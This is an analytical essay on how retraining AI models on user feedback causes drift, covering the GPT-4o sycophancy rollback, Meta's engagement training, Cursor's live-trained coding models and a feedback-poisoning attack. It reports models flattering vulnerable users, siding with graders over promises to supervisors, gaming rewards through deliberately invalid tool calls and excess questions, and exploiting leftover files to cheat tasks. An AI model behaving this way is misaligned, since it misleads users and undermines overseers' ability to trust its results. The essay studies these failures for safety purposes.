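The strongest reason to doubt these results is that no real person rated anything. Language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Unlike in real life, the booking tool failed every time, and users who took risks reliably enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a model can learn to find even a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real vulnerable people would also have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead human evaluators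 about whether answers were correct.

The reply is convincing but limited. The notes in the experiment made exploitable users unusually easy to recognise, and the simulated users rated every response, which provided far more feedback than a deployed chatbot gets. Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, if 2% of users were exploitable, a service with ten million messages a day would collect about 200 hearts a day from them, and only some of those would reward bad advice. The researchers suspect that the number of such examples matters more than their share. If so, a large service could accumulate enough of them, while a small one might not.

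### Evidence from real people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds evidence from real people to the simulations. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less inclined to repair the relationship. Users also preferred sycophantic responses, so their positive ratings could teach a model to flatter more. The experiment did not include retraining a model on user feedback, but it suggests that users who reward unhelpful validation, which seemed the least realistic part of the simulations, are fairly ordinary.

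Teaching users to spot flattery may not help much. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes focus groups with people who used chatbots for emotional support. One participant wanted to warn others about "glazing", slang for heavy flattery, but participants who recognised obvious sycophancy still felt drawn to it.

Users may also reward a harmless trait that makes a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. The researchers chose warmth as the goal, so the study doesn't show what training on user ratings would do. But if users rate warm replies more highly, training on those ratings could produce the same errors even if no user rewarded a wrong answer.

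This doesn't mean companies should penalise warmth. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out that some sycophancy tests count validation and positive language as warning signs, although both help people talk across disagreements. They made language models more receptive in this way without making them defer more to the user's views. A test for drift should therefore check whether the advice itself changes, because a friendlier tone can be an improvement.

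### Chat products that train on engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how a company did this deliberately. Meta trained fifteen successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Eight versions reached the public, and seven of them increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests against a baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in the team's measure of engagement breadth and 19.4% in its measure of engagement depth.

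Meta had plenty of direct user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes. The team found them noisy even after heavy filtering. It made the preferences of trained annotators the main reward. Of the user signals, it ultimately used only predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, which helped select training examples. The team also filtered out some comparisons where the two replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer replies or more emoji.

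This is a practical argument against training heavily on raw user ratings, and it comes from a company with strong commercial reasons to use them. Using annotators also makes it harder for the model to learn one person's weaknesses. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta chose its models partly by how much people used them, so the incentive to hold users' attention remained. A seven-day test can't show whether a year of daily conversation leaves someone better off.

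Nie and colleagues also describe keeping each training step large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting, in which the reward model's score rises without a matching gain among real users. A company can therefore have its own reasons to limit the size of each step. But Meta chose its steps to increase engagement, and it intended its fifteen versions to add up to a large change.

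Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, described training for engagement in the 2023 paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Robert Irvine and colleagues. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One involved a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues say the published messages resemble what their own models produced and could have resulted from training on user feedback. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish the cause, because there are only a few cases and the models weren't available to examine.

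Training on user reactions can also improve a model. Wang and colleagues used nearly 89,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Automatic labelling had found dissatisfied users in about 12% of them and satisfied users in about 5%. The researchers used replies that drew complaints as bad examples, then showed the current model each complaint and had it write a new reply as the good example. Two rounds of this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that used replies people had liked as its good examples lowered the score to 37.9.

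The methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't prove that complaints are a better signal than praise. A model plausibly learns more from "this doesn't run" than from a heart, but people also complain when a model correctly tells them they're wrong, and WildBench doesn't show whether the new model gives in more easily.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model might learn to flatter, or it might learn the more general habit of reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, an Apollo Research and OpenAI study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reward-seeking from ordinary good behaviour. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They found that later checkpoints sided more with the grader.

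Researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finished tasks. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy taught that it rewards honesty. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

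The run focused on capabilities and the checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures don't apply to the o3 that people used. The grader was an automated program that scores code, and nobody has shown that thumbs-up ratings produce the same shift. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently in conversation, where it might rely on cues about user satisfaction without thinking about a grader.

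If models learn to follow whoever is scoring them, they become harder to test. Such a model may behave well in a test because it predicts that the tester will reward good behaviour. Its measured drift from the original version would then be small on test prompts and larger with users, whose approval depends on different things.

### Deliberate poisoning of feedback

Users may also manipulate a system on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them set out to teach it abuse. Within a day it was posting racist messages, a failure obvious to anyone who read them, and Microsoft took it offline.

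*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies, like any other user. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and approves it whenever it appears. When the company later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's, the change reaches all users. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter open model, 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000 raised the rate at which the model chose false statements about an imaginary animal from 5% to as much as 65%, while barely changing its general knowledge scores.

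Honest ratings weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned ratings about a false financial story among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the falsehood 73% of the time, up from 34% before. Hillel and colleagues think this happens because the poisoned ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract that shift.

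Those figures come from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open questions about the imaginary animal or the news story, the model usually gave its original answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to spread and appeared in 60% of answers to open coding questions, perhaps because the model could already write the code both safely and unsafely. The researchers didn't test the private defences of commercial systems, so it is unclear how well such an attack would work on one.

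### What a cap on each user's influence would stop

A company can limit how many ratings from one account enter training. If the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the data, the limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. A limit of 0.1% would allow one account to supply 1,000 ratings in a set of a million. With a limit of five ratings, an attacker who needs 100 would have to control twenty accounts.

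The cap also has to apply across updates. Composer's fastest schedule is one update every five hours. An account allowed five ratings per update could contribute 100 in a little over four days. If the effects of those ratings accumulate, frequent updates would weaken the cap unless the company counts ratings over weeks or months. Meta's system has a related rule that limits each AI character to 3% of the selected conversations. This keeps a popular character from dominating the data but doesn't limit any one user.

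A per-user cap would stop a lone attacker and reduce the weight of people who rate all day. It would do much less against a crowd like the one that taught Tay, or against someone who can easily create many accounts. It would do almost nothing about the 2%, who would number 200,000 in a service with ten million users, because any cap would allow each of them at least one sincere rating. It also wouldn't affect what an assistant stores in its notes about one person.

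To deal with those sincere ratings, a company would have to change what it rewards or leave some of them out of training. After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify exploitable users so that the company could exclude them. Carroll had no results but thought this might work, since the trained model's reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a person vulnerable. A company that did this would keep a record of which users are easiest to manipulate, and it would lose their genuine complaints along with their misplaced praise.

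## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The second, longer explanation described how the company had built the update and why its checks had missed the problem.

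### How the changes combined

A major update to GPT-4o often contained many small changes to the training process. OpenAI tested them separately, combined them into a single model and then evaluated that model for launch.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI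 employees, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Training changes that are harmless individually can cause sycophancy in combination. Suppose that under the old training process, a correction scores 1 point more than an answer that agrees with the user's mistake. The ratings reward adds 0.6 points to agreeing answers, and some other change adds 0.5. With either change alone, the correction still scores higher, so training makes agreement rarer. With both, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher, so training makes agreement more common. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards. But if the real changes worked similarly, only a test of the combined model could have caught the problem. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

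### Why the checks passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on stored prompts, covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

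The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on misuse by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Telling someone that their bad business plan is brilliant may harm that person, but it doesn't help a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it mostly used those tests to track progress and did not let them block a launch directly.

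Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

That result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage, but the company had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A good score on those ratings mostly showed that the training had worked, and was little evidence of whether it had been a good idea. Choosing the favourite from several candidate models added pressure in the same direction, as best-of-N sampling does when choosing among single responses.

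Only the least formal check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", picked up the problem. In this check, experienced staff talk to the new model before each launch. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH off because it did too much to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive.

The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the people who decided to launch knew of a fairly specific objection, or could have learned of one by asking.

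OpenAI launched anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, since only a few testers had felt uneasy, and a company that let any uneasy tester stop a release would stop many harmless ones. But the testers' complaint was specific enough to measure. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs and compared how often HH and the previous version endorsed them.

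### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly because it required no change to the weights. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable.

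The previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

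There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their reporting doesn't establish which version each person used, or that sycophancy caused the crises.

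This complicates the argument that live use corrects itself. Users caught HH within a weekend because its flattery was sudden and absurd. But GG was less extreme, and it had been public for about a month when OpenAI went back to it as the safe choice.

### Which limit would have helped

Limiting how often OpenAI could release updates would have done very little. About four weeks separated GG from HH, so a limit of one major update a month would have delayed HH by a few days at most. A three-month limit would have delayed it longer, but OpenAI would still have had no sycophancy test and an A/B test that favoured flattery. Slower releases might also have made the cause harder to find, since each update would probably have combined more changes.

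The effect a step limit would have had is less clear. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, which suggests that nobody there considered it a big step. The company has not published a KL divergence between the two versions, but it may well have been large, because a change of tone affects almost every answer. A cap on how much more often each new version may endorse a false belief would have addressed the problem more directly, but it would have required the test that OpenAI lacked.

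Since GG was already too sycophantic, a cumulative limit measured from an older version would have counted both GG's increase in sycophancy and the later update's. It would also have given OpenAI a better version to return to. OpenAI does not point out these advantages in its own explanations. Returning to the older version would have meant losing GG's progress in mathematics and coding, at least until OpenAI could train those abilities again without the flattery.

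An exposure limit looks most promising. OpenAI already had a kind of exposure limit in its small A/B test, but the trouble came when it expanded the release from that small group to everyone in about a day. If it had given the new version, HH, to 5% of users and watched for the same weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have received it instead of 500 million, which is still enough people to notice the chatbot's excessive praise.

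Running the A/B test for longer would not have been enough. HH had won on daily return, among other measures, so another month of the same measurements might have made it look even better. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind because people described what was wrong with the answers. During a slow release, a company would need to read such complaints and a sample of conversations, and give someone the authority to stop the release because of them.

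### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It also planned to offer some new models first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. Volunteers aren't typical users, but that may be useful, because ChatGPT's most vocal users were the ones who objected to HH.

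The promise to block launches matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also hard to check, since OpenAI set no threshold for how much sycophancy is too much and the public never sees versions the company decides not to release.

In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery or come to regret the decisions it encouraged, but not if they talk to a flattering chatbot every day for a year and are still very happy with it.

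In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside tests support this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two models in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found that, in the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and less likely to reinforce delusions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab also compared the models, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

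Results for the same 56 conversations differed greatly between the chat interface and the API, the connection that lets other software use a model. One likely reason, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), is that chat products add their own instructions and moderation. Researchers usually test through the API because it makes thousands of tests easy to automate, but a sycophancy test meant to protect ChatGPT's users has to run on ChatGPT as they receive it.

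Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever before and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This gave staff a reason to favour any version that, like HH, brought people back every day, though it doesn't prove that later models became more sycophantic.

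### Sycophancy in current models

Since then, some kinds of sycophancy have faded and at least one has grown. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if, based on the trend across models, a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But the tendency to adjust praise to the user's preferences had grown stronger. Developers may have found the first problem easier to fix because factual questions have right answers to train and test against, while there is no similar standard for how much praise a poem deserves.

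In a broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024.

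Averages also hide large differences between topics. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models endorsed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than humans did. A launch test built mainly from factual questions would miss most of this sycophancy.

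Conlon and Schwardmann also have evidence that users do not always reward more flattery. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Participants then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant.

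The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, but it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this effect almost disappeared. The extra flattery removed most of the advice's influence, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

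These ratings are hard to reconcile with the A/B test that HH won. People may like flattery only up to a point, and the researchers' more sycophantic chatbot went further than any of the 102 models. Their participants were also solving set problems, while ChatGPT's users bring their own plans and worries, for which praise is probably more welcome. HH also differed from its predecessor in other ways that users may have liked. The experiment at least suggests that optimising for user approval doesn't have to keep making models more sycophantic, and that the result depends on what people are using the model for when they rate it.

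### The goblins

OpenAI had also promised users a choice of personalities, and one of these led to a much slower drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. This did not seem especially alarming, and nobody found the cause until a bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

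The mentions of goblins came mostly from a personality called Nerdy, which users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. When staff compared answers to the same task, this reward gave higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

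OpenAI gave the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The company also reused some of the model's own responses as examples for further training. Training on responses that mentioned goblins made the model mention them more often, and these new responses could then end up in the next set of examples.

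This case shows a trait building up over several releases because it happened to correlate with reward, as the theory predicts, although the original push came from a reward that OpenAI had designed rather than from users' ratings. Nobody would have written a penalty for goblins in advance, and an average KL limit would probably have missed them too. If one response in a thousand mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1, a 175% increase adds only about 0.001 to the divergence, far below the cap of 0.03 used in the earlier examples. Comparing how often every word appears in the new version's responses and in those of a much older version would have revealed the increase without anyone having to guess the word. This comparison would work less well for a habit such as deference, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

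The repair was also slow. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. Going back to an older checkpoint would not have fully fixed the problem, because the training examples also contained goblins and could have taught the next model the same habit.

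## Coding models retrained on live use every few hours

Cursor has released new versions of its coding models several times a day. OpenAI left about four weeks between the two GPT-4o updates that made ChatGPT too flattering, and the extra time didn't help. Cursor's engineers argue that frequent releases make each update better and that live users make a model's mistakes easier to catch. For code, their argument about better updates is more convincing than their argument about catching mistakes.

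### Tab's suggestions

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions interrupt the person typing, so in 2025 Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer of them. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter that looked at 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead trained Tab itself on acceptances and rejections to teach it when to suggest nothing. The reward they use also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

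The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but reject fewer. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that writes whole changes to a program and can read files and run commands. Companies mostly train such models on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person.

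Each cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from people's work with the current checkpoint. Cursor records how people respond to the model's output, turns these responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

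In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. These are modest gains, but a company that can repeat them every few weeks will soon have a much better product. Edit retention and response times could also improve if Composer attempted fewer difficult edits.

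Cursor has reported updating Composer as often as every five hours, and Tab's cycle is shorter still, at 1.5 to 2 hours. Both are unusually fast. The Tab engineers wrote that most providers release a new language model only every few months, under a new name. Meta released eight versions of the model behind its AI characters between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. In addition to live use, Cursor trains its models on synthetic tasks, and it used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Cursor, which SpaceX finished buying in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), also describes a wide range of training tasks for the newer Grok 4.6.

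### Why fresh data matters

Tab's training estimates which small change to the weights would raise the average reward. The estimate rests on a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of ln π(action) ],

where π(action) is the probability that the model takes the action. In words, training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The average on the right has to run over actions drawn from the model being changed. After one update the model is different, and the old actions no longer give the right average.

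Suppose programmers most often accept three-line suggestions, but Tab currently writes one or two lines. Its data will favour longer suggestions, and one update will move it in the right direction. Ten updates on the same data could push it to ten lines, because the data contain no rejections of suggestions that long. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data can push a behaviour past the point where it helps, as in this example. With fresh data, rejections appear as soon as the suggestions get too long.

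Engineers can partly correct for stale data by reweighting it. If the new version is five times as likely as the old one to give some response, that response gets five times the weight. But a few responses then dominate the estimate, which makes it noisy. Meta's training combines such weights with clipping, which works like a small step limit inside the training algorithm. Once a response's probability has changed by a set proportion, the training objective no longer rewards shifting it further.

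On-policy training also seems to preserve more of a model's existing abilities than training it to imitate examples from elsewhere. Many different policies can solve a new task, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to arrive at one close to the original model. Imitation can take the model arbitrarily far from the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines why, since the mathematics might suggest the opposite. Imitation penalises a model for missing any part of the target behaviour, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on one part, which could plausibly make it lose old skills. In a toy model built from bell curves, reinforcement learning can cause more forgetting than imitation if the starting policy has a single peak. It causes less if the policy has several peaks, which is probably closer to a language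 model with many skills.

Those two papers compare reinforcement learning with imitation, so they don't show that five-hour-old data is much better than five-day-old data. Nie and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained two copies of one checkpoint of Meta's character model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts did better in an A/B test, by 10.6% on engagement depth and 1.6% on breadth. Their reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on annotations up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the late September batch, but on only 57% of comparisons from October. Guessing would give 50%.

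Meta's twelfth version overshot. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the ceiling. Meta adopted this limit on step size because bigger steps hurt its own results.

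The technical case for speed is therefore fairly good. A company that wants to change a model by a given amount will probably do it more accurately in many small steps, with new data after each, than in one large step on old data. But fresh data makes training better at raising whatever the reward measures. In Meta's experiment the reward measured engagement, so training would reinforce a flattering suggestion as much as a useful one if both raised engagement equally.

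### What waiting would buy

On-policy data doesn't always require a release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated training run that sent new weights to the machines generating the data at every step, sometimes while the model was in the middle of a task. No customer used these intermediate versions. A release is necessary only when the reward comes from customers, and even then a company could send each new checkpoint to only some of them. One percent of Tab's requests over a two-hour cycle would be about 330,000. Composer's reward is noisy and needs large batches, so a small share of its users might not provide enough data in five hours.

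The case for waiting between releases is that a company can learn more about the model in the meantime. At OpenAI, the only check that caught GPT-4o's flattery was having a few experienced people talk to the model. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for that, so Composer's safety between releases depends mostly on automatic tests. The cycle is also too short to see how the code performs a week later.

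Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each of the 33 releases that fit into a week at Composer's fastest pace lowered a test score by 0.2 points, which random variation could easily hide, the score would fall by more than six points. In coding, such a decline is easy to check for, because Cursor can run old and new versions on the same tasks. On one edition of CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 44.2% and Composer 2 61.3%. Such a test lets a team compare today's checkpoint with one from last month as easily as with one from this morning.

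### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes an instruction called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, and Composer learned to write invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer gets right 20% of the time, trying scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call gets no score because it is discarded. Training made real attempts at hard tasks less likely but never discouraged invalid calls, so invalid calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping them in the data and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the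 problem.

The second hack was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single question looked wrong. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

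In both cases, Composer had learned to avoid being scored. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a similar option, since showing nothing scores 0, and this works because Cursor chose the threshold at which Tab should show nothing. Composer's ways of avoiding a score were unintended gaps in how its work was counted. They also show that acceptance rates and surviving edits are poor measures on their own, because a model can improve both by avoiding hard cases. A company should therefore also measure how much work the model does.

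One of Cursor's other tests is for over-eager editing. The right response is to answer a question without changing the code, so a model that never edited anything would do very well on this test.

### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but they rely on users to expose it. In simulation, by contrast, a model that hacks the reward just gets a higher score. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

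Both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor credits its monitoring with finding the second. Each user saw a reasonable question, and only someone looking at thousands of conversations together could see that the model was asking questions instead of making edits.

Cheating in simulation can also be detected. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools, and no customer was involved.

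Users are much better at catching code that fails quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and users complain about or delete a program that crashes. An edit with a security hole draws neither response and stays in the codebase, so it counts as a success by Cursor's main measure. In poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, insecure programming habits spread more easily than false facts, which is a reason to take this problem seriously. If an ordinary flaw takes two weeks to surface, Composer could have gone through 67 checkpoints by then, and nobody would know which of them introduced the habit.

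The delay before user feedback arrives will probably grow. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. There will be less feedback, but it should be more reliable because people will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. A five-hour cycle makes sense when most feedback arrives within an hour, but less so for tasks that take a day.

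### Learning from finished code

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model that learns from what programmers eventually write. More than 10,000 people a day use it at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, the text now between those two pieces becomes an example of what the model should have suggested. A second language model cuts the example down to a useful length, and further checks remove broken code, passwords and malicious patterns. The completion model then learns to imitate what remains.

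Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. When Tencent deployed the model to outside customers, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the improvement wasn't specific to one company's staff.

Dong and colleagues made these gains without updates nearly as frequent as Cursor's. Their main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and they attribute the progress to better extraction, filtering and mixing of the data. A direct comparison with Tab would be unfair because the starting model and product differ, but fast releases clearly aren't the only way to learn a lot from users.

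The same drift toward doing nothing occurred here. Sometimes the right suggestion is an empty one, but a model trained on too many empty examples stops making suggestions that would have helped. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one empty example for every ten others, and the empty share had to shrink as the data grew.

Finished code is a richer signal than a rejection because it contains an answer, though not always a good one. Dong and colleagues worry that the system will treat a programmer's quick hack as the correct solution. When someone accepts a suggestion unchanged, the model's own output can become its next training example, which is how mentions of goblins became more common in OpenAI's models.

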